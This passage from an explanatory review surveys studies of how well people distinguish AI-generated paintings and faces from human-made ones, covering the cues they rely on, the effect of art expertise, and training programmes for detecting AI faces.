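| Technical cue | hands, errors, makes no sense | 13.9% | 33% |
| Personal liking | I like it, favourite | 3.3% | 61% |
| Intention | deliberate, thoughtful | 2.9% | 68% |
| Lack of merit | generic, soulless, boring | 2.8% | 22% |
| Merit | beautiful, creative, emotional | 1.7% | 80% |
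| Polish | too perfect, too clean, glossy | 1.4% | 28% |
| All explanations | | 100% | 50% |

The last column shows whether people took each reason as a sign of human or AI work, but not whether they were right. In 80% of the answers that cited merit, people said a person had made the picture. Those answers would all be correct if people had made all six pictures, and all wrong if AI had.

Explanations that mentioned merit came with a "human" answer 20 percentage points more often than other explanations of the same picture, and those that mentioned a technical cue came with one 19 points less often. Differences between the six pictures therefore do not fully explain why some reasons accompany "human" answers more often than others.

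Surprisingly, people who called a picture dull answered "AI" more consistently than people who mentioned hands or errors. One reason is that keyword matching counts a mention of errors the same way whether the person found any or not. For example, one respondent who answered "human" had noticed small details "that are not artefacts", and this still counted as a technical cue. But some respondents did interpret the same cue in opposite ways. One wrote that a picture "looks too boring for an AI", and another thought a figure's symmetry was probably too good for AI and leaned towards "human".

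The shares in the table are probably too low. They add up to 26%, so at least 74% of the explanations contained none of the keywords, and some of these must have expressed the same ideas in other words. Chen and colleagues did not check their keywords against human readers' judgments. Technical cues would probably have been even more common if Alexander had not removed the AI pictures with obvious defects.

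### Accuracy by strategy

After the test, respondents also chose their main strategy from a list of six. Chen and colleagues compared these choices with the scores:

| Main strategy | Respondents | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for telltale textures | 2,054 | 62.3% |
| Looked for minor errors, such as in hands | 3,703 | 61.9% |
| Judged good or creative art human | 1,209 | 59.3% |
| Guessed which themes humans would paint | 1,396 | 58.9% |
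| Judged technically impressive art human | 182 | 58.7% |
| Judged technically impressive art AI | 477 | 58.5% |

The best and worst strategies differ by less than four percentage points in accuracy, or about two pictures out of 50. Luck alone makes a bigger difference to any one person's score. Someone with a 60% chance of judging each picture correctly would typically score about seven points above or below 60% on a set of 50.

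People who looked for textures or errors did slightly better than people who thought about themes, and with thousands of respondents, the difference can't be due to chance. The strategy may not be the cause, though, because people with more experience of AI images may have chosen to look at textures. Alexander's screening may also have narrowed the gap.

The last two rows of the table help test whether technical skill is a valid cue. One group took impressive technique as a sign of a person and the other as a sign of AI, so if the cue had been reliable, one group should have clearly outscored the other. Their scores differ by 0.2 points. Either technique hardly distinguished the human pictures from the AI ones in this test, or the respondents relied on it less than they said. The second explanation is quite possible, because both groups did better than guessing, which suggests they used other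 cues.

Confidence was a somewhat better guide than strategy. When respondents named the one picture they were most confident a person had made, they were wrong 30% of the time, compared with roughly 42% for all their "human" answers.

### Cues people name and cues they use

People may not follow the strategy they say they use. Chen and colleagues found that respondents who said they mainly looked for minor errors were 23.4 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favourite. The difference was 23.8 points among those who said they judged good or creative art to be human-made. If liking a picture led people to answer "human", it did so about equally in both groups.

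de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, give a clearer example, because they varied one cue themselves. They showed 255 engineering students at Delft University of Technology pairs of pictures of cars or buildings. One picture in each pair was a photograph and the other came from Midjourney 6.1. Each picture showed either an ordinary design or a futuristic one. Students had up to five seconds to pick the AI image, and then learned whether they were right.

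| AI image | Photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Futuristic | Ordinary | 91.3% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 75.8% |
| Futuristic | Futuristic | 70.6% |
| Ordinary | Futuristic | 55.4% |

The students evidently took a futuristic design as a sign of AI, so they were almost always right when the AI image was the futuristic one but did little better than guessing when the photograph was. The cue didn't help overall, because half of the photographs and half of the AI images showed futuristic designs.

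When both pictures showed the same kind of design, the students' d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well people tell two categories apart, averaged about 0.9. It was about 1.0 higher when only the AI image was futuristic and about 0.7 lower when only the photograph was. On average, the futuristic look influenced the students about as much as all the other differences between the AI images and the photographs combined. The pairs contained different pictures, so some of this effect could come from the particular cars and buildings.

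Afterwards the students described how they had decided. A language model sorted their answers, which could mention several cues:

| Cue | Students who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Lighting, reflections and shadows | 135 |
| Background, surroundings or sky | 94 |
| Too perfect, smooth or blurred | 91 |
| Unrealistic shapes or futuristic design | 79 |
| Knowing the real object or place | 46 |
| Lettering, logos or number plates | 43 |
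| Colour or glow | 35 |
| Intuition | 31 |

Only 79 students (31%) mentioned unrealistic or futuristic shapes. If these students had always picked the futuristic picture as the AI image, they would have scored 100% when the AI image was futuristic and 0% when the photograph was. If nobody else used this cue, the gap between the two kinds of pair would have been 31 percentage points for the whole group. The actual gap was 36 points, so several students must have relied on futuristic design without mentioning it, unless the pictures in one kind of pair were also easier for some other reason.

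De Winter and colleagues also tracked the students' eyes. Most students looked at the left-hand picture first. In pairs with one futuristic and one ordinary picture, students looked first at an AI image on the left 88% of the time if it was the futuristic one and 78% of the time if it was the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that students may have started judging the pictures out of the corner of their eye. But the futuristic AI images tended to have more contrast and more detailed textures, which could attract attention on their own.

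Eye-tracking can't show whether people use the cues they name. For one pair of cars, the students looked mostly at the front of the car, especially its logo, which fits the 43 who said they checked logos and lettering. But de Winter and colleagues point out that a logo in the middle of a picture also draws the eyes of people who don't intend to check it. Somebody looking at a shiny bonnet could be checking the reflections, the badge or the shape. The scores on the four kinds of pair are better evidence, because the researchers knew which feature differed.

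### Artists and other experienced judges

In the AI Art Turing Test, people with no familiarity with human art scored 59.0%, while people who called art their job or greatest passion scored 66.9%. This gap is twice as large as the one between the best and worst strategies. Scores also rose with familiarity with AI art, from 58.1% among people with none to 64.9% among those who regularly generate or critique AI images. Some of the art experts may have recognized more of the human works, which would raise their scores even if they were no better at judging unfamiliar pictures.

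*Organic or Diffused* avoided this problem by discarding answers about pictures that participants had seen before, and it found larger differences. Non-artists had a d′ of about 0.5, professional artists about 1.4 and experts about 1.9. These values are slightly too high because the researchers left out "not sure" answers.

The experts in that study drew on knowledge of materials that most viewers don't have. In a sketch, they noticed lines that matched neither pencil nor charcoal, although an artist usually uses one or the other. In a watercolour, they objected to white strokes on top of dark quills, because watercolour is transparent and painters normally work from light to dark. They also noticed a patch of water where the paint had spread the wrong way.

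These rules have exceptions. Many watercolour painters add highlights in opaque white at the end, and some artists combine pencil with charcoal. The researchers expect knowledge of how artists use their materials to remain useful as generators improve, since it differs so much from the statistical patterns that detection software uses. This seems optimistic, because a generator can learn the look of wet watercolour from pictures alone.

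It is also unclear how much of the experts' success came from knowing art, because the researchers had chosen these 13 people for their experience of identifying AI images. They did worst on images from Adobe Firefly, then the newest of the main generators, recognizing 65% of them, compared with 87% to 96% of the images from the other four systems. The professional artists, who had less experience of AI images, recognized 75% of the Firefly images. The researchers suspect that the experts had grown used to the mistakes of popular generators. The experts gave only about two dozen answers per generator, so their low Firefly score could be chance, but it is what we would expect if part of their skill was familiarity with particular systems.

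Experts have a smaller advantage when expertise is defined more broadly. *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* (Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025) compared 71 people who had studied or worked in photography, film, design, advertising or similar fields with 90 people who had not. Participants judged 24 AI images from March 2024 and 8 human-made images from a stock library. People with a background in these fields recognized AI images about as often as the others did (62.1% against 60.3%), but they recognized more of the human-made ones (82.6% against 74.9%). Their d′ was about 1.2, compared with 0.9 for the others. Their training seems to have helped mainly by making them less likely to mistake a human-made image for an AI one.

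Some people may judge images well without any visual training. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* reports that a general ability to recognize objects predicted how well people judged AI faces, even when the researchers controlled for age, gender and intelligence. In a harder second study, people with more of this ability also learned to sort the faces correctly more quickly, without being told which answers were right. They seemed to rely less on any single obvious cue and to combine several subtle ones.

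### *American Gothic* and its AI counterpart

The most recent test of art education found no consistent benefit from it. Huang, Shen and Gan (2026), in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, showed 356 people six pairs of pictures and asked which one in each pair AI had made. The researchers paired well-documented oil paintings with counterparts they generated in Stable Diffusion 3.5. They used detailed prompts describing the paintings, and in some cases also gave the system the original to rework. From 120 generated images, they kept six that closely matched the originals and had no obvious flaws.

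Participants were right 54.9% of the time, but this average hides large differences between the pairs:

| Human painting | Correct answers | Participants who took the human painting for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frans Hals, *The Merry Drinker* | 86.2% | 13.8% |
| James McNeill Whistler, portrait of Arthur Jerome Eddy | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| John Smibert, *Richard Bill* | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Joshua Reynolds, *Lady Sarah Bunbury Sacrificing to the Graces* | 53.4% | 46.6% |
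| Giovanni Battista Moroni, *Gian Lodovico Madruzzo* | 39.9% | 60.1% |
| Grant Wood, *American Gothic* | 32.6% | 67.4% |

People did better than guessing only because of the Hals pair; accuracy on the other five averaged 48.7%. For the Moroni and Wood pairs, most people saw a difference between the two pictures but drew the wrong conclusion from it, like the people in 1966 who mistook Mondrian's painting for the computer's work.

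This is surprising because *American Gothic* is one of the best-known American paintings, and nearly all of Gajewska's students could tell Klimt's *The Kiss* from an AI variation on it. Huang and colleagues did not ask whether participants knew the paintings, and many may not have. The AI version also kept the couple, the pitchfork, the house and the colours almost exactly where Wood had put them, so a vague memory of the painting would have matched both pictures.

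Huang and colleagues think Wood's style misled people. He painted smooth surfaces, hard outlines and two stiff figures facing the viewer, all of which many people now expect from AI. Hals painted with loose, uneven strokes, and the AI version of his picture was visibly smoother. A viewer who always assumed the tidier picture was AI would have been right about the Hals but could easily have been wrong about the Wood.

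This explanation fits the Moroni less well. According to the researchers, the AI version of that portrait was somewhat smoother and more regular than the original, so viewers who distrusted smoothness should have got it right. They suggest that something else about the sixteenth-century painting, such as its unusual forms, looked artificial to modern viewers. But they compared the pictures only after seeing the results, and with six pairs it is easy to find a plausible reason for each one. Showing people the same Wood painting with rougher brushwork would be a better test.

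Education made no consistent difference. The 78 participants with no art background were right 46.6% of the time, the 221 with some background 58.4%, and the 57 with a professional background 52.6%. Only the difference between the first two groups was statistically reliable. The professional group was small and older than the others, and its true average could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 59%.

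Even the top of that range is well below the 66% that professional artists scored on oil and acrylic paintings in *Organic or Diffused*. Differences between the AI images may explain much of the gap. The images in the earlier study were generated from captions alone, so their compositions were new. Huang and colleagues' images closely followed a master's composition, which left fewer faults for trained viewers to notice. The artists in the earlier study were also volunteers recruited through an appeal on social media, and they probably cared more than most about spotting AI.

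The three groups in Huang and colleagues' study reported relying on much the same cues. Participants ranked four kinds of detail by how much they relied on them, and 245 gave a complete ranking. Faces came first for 47% and hands for 31%, while 60% put the background last. Professionals put hands first more often than people with no art background (41% against 26%), but there were only 39 professionals, so the difference could be due to chance.

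The Delft students, by contrast, mentioned backgrounds more than almost anything else. They were looking at cars and buildings, so they had no faces to check. The cues people report depend partly on what a picture contains and partly on what the questionnaire offers. Huang and colleagues' list left out brushwork, smoothness and composition, which they think misled people about *American Gothic*. Similar rankings therefore don't show that artists and other people judged the paintings the same way.

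### Teaching people to find mistakes

Art school may be a poor way to learn to recognize AI images because it doesn't teach that skill. Several teams have tried teaching it directly, mostly with images of faces.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a five-minute lesson on the mistakes generators make. They showed participants six AI faces and pointed out what was wrong with each, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the forehead oddly. Participants then judged ten faces with feedback and saw the six examples again. All the AI faces came from StyleGAN3, a successor to the GAN in Miller and colleagues' experiment.

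Separate groups took the test with and without the lesson. Some participants were super-recognizers and others were typical viewers:

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Typical viewers: AI faces recognized | 31% | 51% |
| Typical viewers: d′ | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Typical viewers: correct in a paired test | 42% | 48% |
| Super-recognizers: AI faces recognized | 41% | 64% |
| Super-recognizers: d′ | 0.02 | 0.74 |
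| Super-recognizers: correct in a paired test | 54% | 64% |

Typical viewers scored 31% without training and 51% with it, so even trained viewers did no better than guessing. Untrained viewers found AI faces more convincing than real ones, and trained viewers could not tell the two apart. Some of the rise came from greater suspicion. Untrained viewers leaned towards "real" (a c of about −0.34, where negative values mean "real"), and trained viewers did not lean either way. The average d′ and c imply that untrained viewers called about 46% of real faces fake and trained viewers about 51%. The gain was only six points in the paired test, which a general leaning can't affect.

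Super-recognizers benefited more clearly. They recognized many more AI faces after the lesson, and the same calculation suggests that they called real faces AI no more often than before, about 37% of the time. Gray and colleagues had reasoned that super-recognizers would gain less than other people if they were already finding the mistakes in AI faces. They gained about as much, so the researchers conclude that their natural advantage comes from other cues and that the lesson gave them a new one.

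The lesson may have worked partly by slowing people down. Typical viewers took about 3.0 seconds per face with training and 1.6 seconds without it, while super-recognizers took 4.3 seconds with training and 2.2 without. Among the trained typical viewers, those who took longer did better (r = 0.32). The untrained groups had no lesson, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about odd teeth from the effect of looking harder. Adding a group told only to take its time would help settle this.

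Training people to spot flaws in images can help only while the images still contain those flaws. Gray and colleagues describe two experiments with face morphs, which blend photographs of two people so that both can use the same passport. In one, the morphs still had blurred hair and jawlines, and training people to look for these flaws improved detection. In the other, a different team removed the flaws and taught people subtler signs, such as smooth skin, but the training had no effect.

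### Teaching people to notice impressions

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught people to notice six overall impressions of a face: how distinctive, memorable, well proportioned, symmetrical, attractive and expressive it seemed. They did not tell participants how to use these impressions. AI and real faces had differed on most of the six in Miller and colleagues' experiment, and AI faces also tend to be less expressive, according to Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*.

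All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, and mean accuracy nearly doubled. The best made almost no mistakes. People's confidence also began to match their accuracy. A separate group that took the test twice showed that practice did not account for the gain. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada obtained similar results online.

Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at around half or less. That fits StyleGAN faces, which people often judge less accurately than they would by guessing. Gray and colleagues' untrained viewers were right 42% of the time in the paired test, so they could have reached 58% by reversing every answer. If Dawel and colleagues' participants also started near 42%, nearly doubling their accuracy would have taken them above 80%, which means they learned a good deal more than to reverse their answers.

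The gain looks much larger than the one from Gray and colleagues' lesson, but nobody has compared the two methods in one experiment. A student researcher trained the participants in Dawel and colleagues' main study, whereas Gray and colleagues' participants studied alone at a computer for five minutes. A longer lesson on mistakes, with a teacher, might have produced as large a gain.

A third programme, DISCERN-AI, combines both approaches. It tells people which features distinguish StyleGAN2 faces from real ones, then has them learn from examples. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments that tested the programme with 661 people. Gray and colleagues report that DISCERN-AI had a large effect that lasted at least 20 days. They did not test how long the effect of their own lesson lasts.

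### Whether the lessons carry over to other generators

All three programmes used faces from StyleGAN systems, so their results don't show whether trained people would recognize faces from a diffusion model. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) lists this as the next thing to find out, along with how to shorten the training and make its benefits last.

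Lessons about specific mistakes, such as badly drawn teeth, seem least likely to carry over, because another generator may not make them. Dawel and colleagues argue that their method should last longer, because generative AI inherently tends towards typical faces. Evidence from other systems supports them only in part. Ivory and Nightingale found that Adobe Firefly faces were also closer than real ones to the average shape, and Sulimani and colleagues' participants found faces from Generated Photos more attractive than real ones. But Ivory and colleagues' participants thought that Firefly faces were slightly more likely to stand out in a crowd, so a person who had learned that AI faces are less distinctive would be led towards the wrong answer.

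Users can also weaken these impressions by asking a text-to-image system for a crooked nose or a strong expression. The StyleGAN faces in these experiments were made without such prompts, so images from someone trying to deceive would be a harder test of the training.

### Whether training could work for paintings

None of these programmes taught people about paintings, and neither approach would transfer easily to them. A lesson on mistakes would need mistakes that generators make and painters don't. Photographs of faces suit such a lesson because people know what to expect in a face, such as the number of front teeth. Painters distort bodies on purpose or by accident, as Savoldo did, so a beginner who had just learned to look for bad anatomy would probably mistake his painting for an AI image.

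The knowledge that experts used in *Organic or Diffused* would be a better basis for training. Some of it would fit into a short lesson, such as the order in which watercolour painters apply light and dark paint. But each rule covers one medium and has exceptions that take experience to recognize. Even the experts sometimes took human artists' mistakes for signs of AI. A lesson that taught people to find mistakes, but not how often artists make them, could easily increase false accusations.

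Impressions are harder to define for paintings, because there is no typical painting the way there is a typical face. There may be a typical seventeenth-century Dutch portrait or a typical fantasy illustration, so a training course might have to cover one style at a time.

The same impression can also be a sign of AI with one painter and of human work with another. Smoothness separated the Hals from its AI version, but it would have made people suspect the Wood. In van Hees and colleagues' experiment, the most attractive DALL-E 2 pictures were also the easiest to recognize as AI, so a course based on that set might teach people to distrust attractive paintings. They would then do badly on a set where the human works were more attractive.

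Learning from many labelled examples might avoid some of these problems, since nobody has to decide in advance which cue to teach. Such practice could explain why the experts in *Organic or Diffused* did better than other professional artists, although their results for Firefly suggest that practice on some generators may not prepare people for new ones. To find out, researchers would have to train people on several generators and styles and test them on others, with human works in the same styles. They would also need to include many smooth, orderly paintings by people, such as Wood's, so that trainees could not do well just by assuming that clean-looking images are AI-made.
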